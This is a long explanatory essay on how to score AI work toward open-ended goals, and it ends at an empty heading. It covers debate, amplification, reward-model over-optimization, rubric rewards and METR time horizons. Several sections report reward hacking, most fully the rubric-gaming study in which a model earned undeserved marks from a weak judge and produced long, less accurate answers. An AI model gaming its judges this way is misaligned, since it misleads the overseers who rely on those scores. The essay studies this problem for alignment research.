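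Voting can't fix a step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer, because adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. If one step in 10,000 were like this, a 1,000-step task would have about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one, and a million-step task would contain around 100.

A vote also differs from a check because it only picks the most common answer. This is useful when a right answer exists and wrong answers are rarer. If seven out of ten consultants tell the bakery owner to expand, they may be right, or they may all have read the same article about growing demand for sourdough.

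Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether models can carry out a plan. They supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. In a smaller experiment, they also had models split the task, which was multiplying large numbers, and early results were promising. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split, or that would take too much computation to split.

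They also argue that tiny steps are safer, because each model sees and can affect very little and has little opportunity to collude with others. This is a real advantage, but it comes from restricting each model rather than from exact scoring, and it doesn't make the overall plan safe. A million harmless-looking steps could carry out a harmful plan, and a model that sees only one of them couldn't detect it.

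### Splitting questions of judgment

Many questions have no exact answer for a program to check against. Two proposals from AI safety research would split these questions too, until each piece is small enough for a person to judge.

Paul Christiano proposed a method called iterated amplification. Suppose someone must decide whether the bakery should open a shop in the next town. She has several AI assistants, each too weak to answer the whole question. She asks one about rents, another about competing shops and a third about how far the bread can travel before it goes stale, then combines their answers. Developers train a new model to give her combined answer directly. In the next round, she uses copies of the new model as her assistants, so she can tackle harder questions, and the process repeats. Nobody needs a score for the hardest questions, provided that people split the questions and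 combine the answers well at every level.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the idea on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models learned to solve them without seeing the correct answers to the full problems. But a hand-written program split the problems instead of a person, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can split questions of judgment.

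*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that summarized short sections of a novel, then summarized the summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the entire novel. People who had read the books rated about 5 percent of the final summaries as good as a typical summary by a person. Many of the others read like lists of events.

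Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so summarizing books no longer requires this method. One of its weaknesses still matters for other tasks. In a murder mystery, a muddy boot in chapter two may identify the killer in chapter thirty. Someone summarizing only chapter two could reasonably leave out the boot. Every later summary could then be faithful to the text it summarizes, and the final one would still omit a clue central to the plot.

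The other proposal is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which made the better case. The judge only has to follow one line of argument, because the debaters choose which point to dispute.

For example, suppose one system gives the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries, and the other says the total is wrong. The first must give separate totals for the two halves. The second picks the half it thinks contains the error, and they split that half again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single entry, which the judge can compare with a receipt. Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in a class called PSPACE if the debaters were perfect. This class contains the problems a computer can solve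 with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, and probably includes many whose solutions nobody could quickly check directly.

The ledger debate works because the honest debater knows which half contains the error. In 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what happens when the honest debater doesn't know, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a flaw, and neither side knows where it is.

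A plan for the new shop might depend on 200 assumptions, each of which looks 99.5 percent likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. An honest critic can correctly believe that the plan will probably fail and still be unable to name a bad assumption. Any one assumption the judge examines will almost certainly look fine.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover–Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the rules to deal with this. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. In the shop example, it could give every assumption a probability of 99.5 percent, which is enough to cast doubt on the plan. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller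 claim. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

The main condition is that a good argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn its conclusion. A true claim that rests on 200 separate steps could therefore lose, while one with several independent lines of evidence would do better. Nobody knows how many important business decisions have stable arguments behind them. A plan to enter a new market, for example, may well depend on a long chain of guesses.

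Experiments with debate have given encouraging but uneven results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debate. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks with weaker models as judges. Debate usually worked better than a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser.

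All these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed those answers to measure accuracy. They show that debate can help someone reach an answer that other people already know. An owner using debate to choose a company's strategy would have to trust the method without a known answer to check it against.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Splitting is most useful if checking the pieces takes less effort than doing them. Sudoku and Lean proofs suggest that checking is often easier. Christiano thinks this is widely true, but John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks checking is a serious obstacle for most things people care about.

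In Wentworth's mathematical example, the task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops is enough. But checking an arbitrary program can be impossible, because no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will halt.

Christiano replied that you don't have to accept whatever someone hands you. If you ask for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, you can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

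Checking works well when the supplier is merely careless. Wentworth answered that it becomes hard when the supplier is an adversary, who will look for a flawed program that seems obviously fine. The checker has to catch every such program the adversary might submit, because the adversary needs only one to get through.

Christiano's answer again relied on checking being easier than doing. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but once someone points one out, others can usually confirm it easily. So one AI system can write the code while another looks for holes, and people only need to judge the holes the second reports. He said a much better counterexample would be a program with a hole that people couldn't recognize even after someone showed it to them.

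Wentworth thought the lack of such examples proved little, because people would mostly fail to notice them. He also pointed to juries, which often get things wrong even after a lawyer explains the flaws in the other side's case. Juries can fail for many other reasons, so this is fairly weak evidence.

A more troubling gap in Christiano's answer is that confirming individual holes never shows a company that none are left. If a capable system has searched hard and stopped finding holes, that is good evidence, but only if the company can tell that the system searched hard. The obfuscated arguments problem is similar, because there too the critic can't point to the flaw.

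Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applied the dispute to everyday objects. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random item in his house, such as the carpet or the fridge, he would find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. For instance, a badly positioned chair and screen may cause a sore neck hours later, and the owner may never make the connection. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects the work people delegate to AI to have unnoticed flaws too.

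Christiano did not respond to that post, but other readers did, and some said it misrepresented his views. One objected that the claim in dispute is that checking is easier than doing, not that checking is easy. A hidden flaw in a fridge is a reason not to buy it only if you could more easily build a better one yourself. Another reader said that when they researched popular products, they mostly found clever features they hadn't known about.

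These objections make a convincing case for delegating, since almost nobody would be better off making their own fridge, but a less convincing case that the result is safe. Wentworth points out that if even one essential property is hard to check, it doesn't help that all the others are easy to check. Stronger optimization also makes unnoticed properties more of a problem. A fridge manufacturer neglects what buyers overlook, but the fridge still keeps food cold. A much stronger optimizer, scored on buyers' verdicts, might treat the qualities they overlook the way the building manager's optimizer treated the boiler.

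### Splitting up a company

The bakery owner can make a good start. Here are some parts she might give to separate AI systems, with a check for each.

| Part of the job | Possible check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paying staff | Compare payments with contracts and recorded hours | Pressure on staff to leave hours off the record |
| Ordering flour | Replay past sales and count shortages and waste | A change in customers' tastes |
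| Planning deliveries | Measure time and distance | Drivers who speed to meet the schedule |
| Keeping food safe | Read the fridge logs and test samples | Contamination between tests |
| Choosing the next town | None until years after the shop opens | How a shop in a different town would have done |

The checks for the first four parts are imperfect, but they are much better than a single profit figure. AI systems could do a lot of useful work this way, and a system that can only plan van routes has little opportunity to do anything else. To that extent, splitting a task weakens the claim that open-ended goals have no usable score.

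But nobody can mechanically check that the list is complete. The table has no row for treating suppliers honestly, so no system would be responsible for it and no check would detect if it stopped. Simon saw the same risk in architecture, where a requirement that nobody thinks of during the design never gets tested. He mentions that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked.

The owner could ask an AI system to split the task, but then she would need a way to score splits. A system rewarded when every part passes its check could succeed by choosing parts with easy checks. To compare splits by their results, she would need a good score for the whole company, which she lacked in the first place.

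Parts that pass their own checks can also combine badly. Suppose the marketing system runs a Saturday promotion that raises orders by 30 percent, and the staffing system cuts overtime by 20 percent by planning shifts around last year's sales. Both meet their targets, but on Saturday there are too few staff for the extra orders, and some regular customers give up waiting and don't return.

The owner could add a check on the length of the queue, and good managers routinely fix problems like this. Fixing them gets harder as the number of parts grows. Twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the parts in any of these might interact. Simon advised choosing parts that are as self-contained as possible, but still expected people to overlook some of the connections. The navy used round-table meetings, which relied on judgment, to settle the clashes.

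When the whole fails, it may be hard to find out which part was responsible. Wentworth imagines 100 workers building an expensive product that works only if everyone does their job correctly. The product fails, and the worker who made one small connector can't tell whether it caused the failure. Google avoided this difficulty with its scheduling rule because it could measure the whole fleet before and after changing one thing. A company that changes its prices, staff and suppliers in the same year can't easily isolate the effect of each change.

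Choosing the next town is hard to check for a more basic reason. The owner can check separate facts, such as the rent, the population and the number of rival bakeries, but she still has to weigh them against one another and guess how the rivals will respond. Many ideas, including zeppelins and supersonic airliners, looked good until somebody had spent a fortune on them, and reviewing their parts separately did not settle the matter beforehand.

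Even a formal proof might not help someone check an AI's work on an open-world goal. Wentworth imagines an AI system giving him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. Users of the proof assistant Lean have the same problem when they check that a formal statement means what they intended, but they have a precise theorem to compare the statement with.

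Drexler would leave such decisions to people, with AI systems offering options and estimating the costs. This is sensible for a bakery that opens one shop every few years. It is less practical if AI systems run most of a company and make hundreds of small strategic choices a day, such as which customers to favour or which complaints to take seriously. The owner can't consider all of those herself. If she wants to train a system to make them well, she needs a way to rate its choices before the results come in.

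## Learned judges where no exact check exists

The bakery owner can often tell which of two decisions is better, even though she can't write a formula for a good one. Suppose a customer complains about a stale loaf and an AI system drafts two replies, one offering a refund and the other arguing about the date on the bag. She would immediately choose the refund. With enough examples like this, developers can train a judge to predict her choices and use its ratings as a score.

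### Turning comparisons into a score

People first compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair. (A language model can also make the comparisons.) Developers then train a reward model, which takes an answer and gives it a number. If two answers get the numbers r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If the reward model gives two options equal scores, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being chosen. If one option leads by 1 point, its predicted chance is 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points raises that to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the actual choices as well as possible.

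Developers can use the ratings in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the system writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it rates highest. In reinforcement learning, the rating serves as the reward.

A reward model can rate millions of answers that nobody has read. But it was trained on a limited set of examples, and an optimizer will find bad answers that the reward model rates highly as well as good ones.

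### The over-optimization law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, measured how much damage these mistakes do. The researchers needed to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and asking people would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion adjustable numbers, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller judges on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against a small judge and checked the results with the large one.

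At first both ratings rose. Then the large judge's rating levelled off and fell, while the small judge's rating kept rising.

The researchers measured the amount of optimization by how far the system had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the system now gives answer y with probability p(y), and the starting model gave it with probability p₀(y), the divergence is the sum of p(y) × ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over all answers. It is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. If a system now always gives an answer that it used to give a tenth of the time, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

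Let d be the square root of this divergence. For best-of-n selection, the gain in true quality closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the judge's errors pull it back down. Take α = 1 and β = 0.1, which are invented values:

| Distance from the starting model, d | Gain in true quality, R |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
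| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

Quality peaks at d = 5, returns to the unoptimized system's level at d = 10, and falls below that level as d increases further.

Picking the best of n answers gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. With a worse judge, β is larger and the gain peaks sooner. At β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, after about 1,400 answers, and is half as high.

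The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar formula, R = d(α − β ln d).

Larger judges and more comparisons both helped, though judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A system five times as large exploited the judge no more than a smaller one did, which may also be encouraging, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They also warned that none of their systems was capable enough to manipulate its judge deliberately, and that the law might not hold for one that was.

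They blame the decline mainly on answers unlike any the judge learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its examples, the judge may learn that longer is always better, and the optimizer then produces answers far longer than anybody wants. Some later methods train a system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, even after correcting for length.

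A recent result adds the number of comparisons to the law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They proved this for a simplified model and then tested it with a judge of 70 billion parameters in the role of the people. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. It implies that comparisons run into steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand to a million doubles ln M, which raises the best achievable gain by only about 41 percent. Allowing K to grow much faster than ln M brings no further benefit and risks a decline.

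Go has no such limit, because a win was still a win however far AlphaGo Zero's play had moved from its random beginnings.

In both sets of experiments, the large judge was right by definition. But people sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, as the person rating the simulated claw did. A reward model trained on such choices will learn the mistake, and collecting more of them won't remove it.

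### Splitting the rating into small marks

A single rating doesn't show what is good or bad about an answer. Many developers now use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one and adds up into a score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing, where teachers have long graded essays this way.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a language model on such scores at the data company Scale AI. Every question had its own rubric. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

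(sum of wⱼcⱼ) / (sum of wⱼ)

A task with an exact check is the special case of a single criterion that a program can test.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

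The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A carefully calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 and explains that more would risk overcorrection, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
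| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the acidity as severe and needing caution | 0.3 | No | No |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **5.3 in total** | **0.32** | **0.49** |

The rubric ranks the safe answer first, but not by much. If a careless judge gave A the fourth mark for showing its steps and overlooked the missing lower dose, A would score 0.45. Adding the formula, the steps and the blood values could raise B's score, whether or not the doctor needed them.

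The best version of this method beat a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it did 7 percent better. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and marked the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain is stronger evidence because the science test has an answer key.

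Language models wrote most of these rubrics from reference answers. In one comparison, rubrics written without reference answers lowered the HealthBench score from 35.9 to 32.0 percent. Leaving out the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that these criteria were not very good, because writing them requires anticipating the errors a model will make.

### Better rubrics and better questions

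Some criteria in an open-ended task may have exact answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Huawei that combines exact checks with a learned judge for questions about images. When a criterion has an exact answer, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't mistakenly enter that value in place of the one in the response. The language model judges the other criteria itself.

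The starting model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. Training it only on exactly checked answers raised the average to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training questions, and training with the mixed rubrics raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. Mixing added 0.8 to 1.7 points, a modest gain that appeared with all three sets of questions.

When the researchers left every criterion to the judge, it was just as accurate on ordinary responses but gave more undeserved marks to responses that other models had written to fool it (21.2 percent, compared with 18.0 percent). An optimizer would probably find this difference, which a test on ordinary responses would have missed.

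Huawei's system also gives no reward to an answer that clearly fails an essential criterion. On the bicarbonate question, this rule would rightly deny a reward to the dangerous answer, but also to the safe one, because the rubric lists the formula as essential.

Some questions are too vague for any good rubric. "Explain machine learning" has so many acceptable answers that a list of required facts would be arbitrary. In *QUBRIC*, a project led by Amazon, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) rewrote such questions before training on them. They collected the main points from several strong models' answers, then built a realistic scenario in which one or two of those points were the answer. Simply asking a model to make questions more specific had worked badly. The model tended to mention guidelines or documents that didn't exist, and the rubric then tested little except whether the system refused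 to answer.

Training on the rewritten questions raised the model's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics on the original questions lowered it to 68.6, so the gain depended on the rewriting. The model also improved by an average of 6.3 points on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, but lost 1.7 points on a test of following exact formatting instructions.

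Zhang and colleagues also tried an ordinary reward model in place of rubrics, and the ArenaHard score fell to 25.8 because the answers had grown so long that they exceeded the benchmark's limits. Adding a length penalty brought the score back to 71.4, close to its starting value.

Rewriting would help the bakery owner with some questions. "How should I grow the business?" could become "Which of these two leases leaves more cash after a year if sales fall by 10 percent?", and a judge can mark the answer quite reliably. But that is a different question, and someone still has to decide whether cash after a year is what matters.

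### How a model gamed its rubrics

The most detailed study of what goes wrong with rubrics also comes from Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in the other, and kept everything else the same.

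A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the answers but never supplied the reward. In a test before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent of each.

This design separates the training judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. If the judge awards a mark that the whole panel rejects, it has probably misread the criterion or the answer. If the panel's models prefer an answer when they use the rubric but rank it lower when they don't, the rubric has probably left something out.

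To find misreadings, the researchers took the marks the model had newly earned in each 25-step interval of training and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Undeserved new marks, weak judge | Undeserved new marks, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

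By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the marks the model was newly learning to earn were undeserved. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model's score rose from 21.4 percent to 29.3 percent by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 percent while the weak judge's rating kept climbing. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9 percent and stayed near there. Gao and colleagues described the same pattern of rise and fall, and the better judge postponed the fall beyond the end of the run.

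The researchers sorted more than 53,000 undeserved marks by cause:

- In 36 percent of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion that had several parts, such as a calculation without the lower dose that should follow it.
- In 35 percent, it gave credit for something that the answer implied but never stated.
- In 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

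The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in almost the same proportions. Training larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, didn't help either, since under the weak judge their share of undeserved marks rose about as much as the small model's.

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that doesn't need an expensive panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's rating peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the answers were written to fit the rubric, so the measure can't be expected to detect anything the rubric omits.

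### What the rubric left out

A stronger judge did not fix the omissions. After the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's three models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4 percent when they did not.

Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

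| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They contained more claims, including more false ones.

In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, 90.2 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6 percent was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing what a good answer should mention is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its result on the others fell slightly. The theory of omitted attributes predicts this sort of trade-off, because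 every extra claim takes the reader's time and adds a chance of error.

This evidence is limited, partly because the judges without a rubric were also AI models. They were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down padding, and different instructions might have narrowed the gap. No doctor compared the two sets of answers. The researchers did only one run for each setting, and they haven't shown that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. On HealthBench's questions, the same trained model lost only 0.24 points overall. Still, all three judges separately found that the medical answers had become less accurate and much less concise, and the answers' length, which can be measured without a judge, had tripled.

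In both subjects, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one. But even in science, where the strong judge got its best result, the resulting model beat the original on only 37.6 percent of questions when the judges had no rubric.

One remedy is to change the rubric before the model learns to exploit it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write short stories and added a new criterion to the rubric every 100 steps, giving the new criterion half the total weight. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compared pairs of stories instead of scoring each one separately. With a fixed rubric, the training reward kept rising, but the stories stopped improving within a few hundred steps. With the changing rubric, the stories were still improving after 1,000 steps.

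People preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5 percent of the time. This is better evidence than another AI judge's opinion, and it shows that judged training can produce real improvement. However, the method needs a supply of sensible new criteria. Writers can suggest plenty for short stories, but the most important criterion for a company might be one that nobody thinks of until something has gone wrong.

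### What a judge could do for a company

According to step 3 of the reply, transformative goals have neither an exact, easily computed score nor a closed domain. A learned judge supplies a score that is easy to compute, so developers can train systems to give medical advice, write fiction and do many other things that no program can check. But the score isn't exact, so the system is again optimizing a proxy.

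Optimists can fairly cite these results as better evidence than Go, because the scores contained errors, strong optimization exploited them, and the typical result was a long-winded answer instead of a disaster. But the systems in these experiments could only produce text for other models or people to rate. A judge doesn't limit what a system can affect, so it has no bearing on the other half of step 3.

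How well a judge would work for the bakery depends on the decision. The owner's choices between replies to complaints are probably good, because she knows her customers and can see the whole reply. Her choices between towns are mostly guesses, and a judge trained on them would reproduce her guesses. She also has no reference answer to base a rubric on. If the rubric gave marks for discussing rent, population and rivals, a long plan that covered all three could outscore a short plan that chose the right town.

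She could still get a lot from an imperfect judge by using it lightly. With the earlier values of α and β, picking the best of 16 drafts gives a d of about 1.4 and a gain of about 1.2, nearly half the maximum. If she reads the winning draft before acting on it, she takes little risk. Months of training against the same judge would be much riskier, especially if the system can sign leases without asking her. The system might move far beyond the kinds of decision the judge learned from. She also couldn't calculate when to stop training, because nobody has measured α or β for running a company.

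## Whether skill carries over from checkable to open-ended work

The bakery owner might not need a judge trained on her own decisions. She could instead use a model trained extensively on mathematics and code, where exact scores are plentiful, and hope that its skill carries over to choosing towns. Banks similarly hire physics graduates in the hope that their skills carry over to finance.

Skill at checkable tasks could plausibly carry over to open-ended work. A model that practises long proofs and programs has to divide a problem into steps, notice when a step has failed and try another way, and planning a new shop takes the same habits. But a coding agent can run its tests after every change and learn within seconds whether the change helped, whereas a shopkeeper may wait a year to find out. If the model's skill consists largely of using quick feedback well, much less of it will carry over.

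The cleanest evidence would come from training a model only on tasks with a checker, then asking people to compare its open-ended work from before and after the training. Most available evidence is weaker because it tracks released models over time, and companies also train those models on human ratings and rubrics. Any improvement in their open-ended work may come from that additional training.

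### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

A few researchers have run small versions of the cleaner experiment. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues first examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. They trained one copy to imitate worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct final answer. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, but the one trained by imitation often got worse at ordinary tasks such as following instructions.

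This is evidence that skill carries over from the kind of training that produced AlphaGo Zero. But most of the tests outside mathematics also had known answers, so they measured carry-over from one checkable task to another.

In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Chuxuan Hu and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning in one field at a time and tested them in several others, including law and finance. The gains carried over inconsistently and could vanish in fields that call for a different style of reasoning.

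Adithya Bhaskar, Xi Ye and Danqi Chen found in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) that training on checkable problems helped little with open-ended requests, such as outlining an essay or planning meals. They then trained models that still reasoned before answering, but had a learned judge score the answers. These models scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat benchmarks than models trained with a judge but without the reasoning. This suggests that reasoning before answering is useful for open-ended work, but that a model needs some practice on such work to use it well.

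All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones. A larger model may have more general skills for the training to strengthen, so the results are a poor guide to how much carry-over to expect in the leading models.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress on checkable work, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours. The model attempts each task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for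 reward hacking and correct the scores.

METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80 percent chance on a 1-hour task, 50 percent on a 4-hour task and 20 percent on a 16-hour task. METR also reports the 80 percent horizon, which for this model would be 1 hour.

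A 4-hour horizon means that a model can do about half of the METR test tasks that take a person 4 hours, not half of all 4-hour jobs. METR's main set contains self-contained technical tasks with precise instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times know no more about the project than a new employee would, so someone familiar with the project might finish much faster. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it succeeded every time on about a third of tasks near that length and failed every time on another third.

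Early in 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The latest estimate, from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

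METR needed harder tasks because the old set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that few people have time to attempt such long tasks, and that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold increase in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute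 tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's researchers found similar exponential growth in most fields in a 2025 comparison, but leading models had a horizon of only about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen, compared with an hour or more for coding. A program can check many of the screen-based tasks, for instance by testing whether the right file exists, so the lack of a checker can't fully explain the gap.

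### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that no program can score. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff rated the designs. This takes judgment because a good evaluation has to be hard to game, cost a reasonable amount to run and measure something that matters, which a design can fail to do even when it looks thorough.

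Press coverage of the result is not quite consistent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's employees found none of the designs useful. But it also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar". METR's wording is the better guide, and it places the best designs close to the threshold.

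Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Philosophy has no answer key, so anyone who runs such a test has to decide whose opinion of an argument counts as correct. Some of the measured gap could come from that choice.

METR has only a few judgment tasks so far. One of its researchers, Matt Putz, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Moving from clearly below a threshold to borderline in a year is progress, but two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

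The contrast also appeared in METR's study of how AI companies use agents internally. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. The agents did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent's actions, both of which a company needs when a rival cuts its prices.

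### Research tasks at OpenAI

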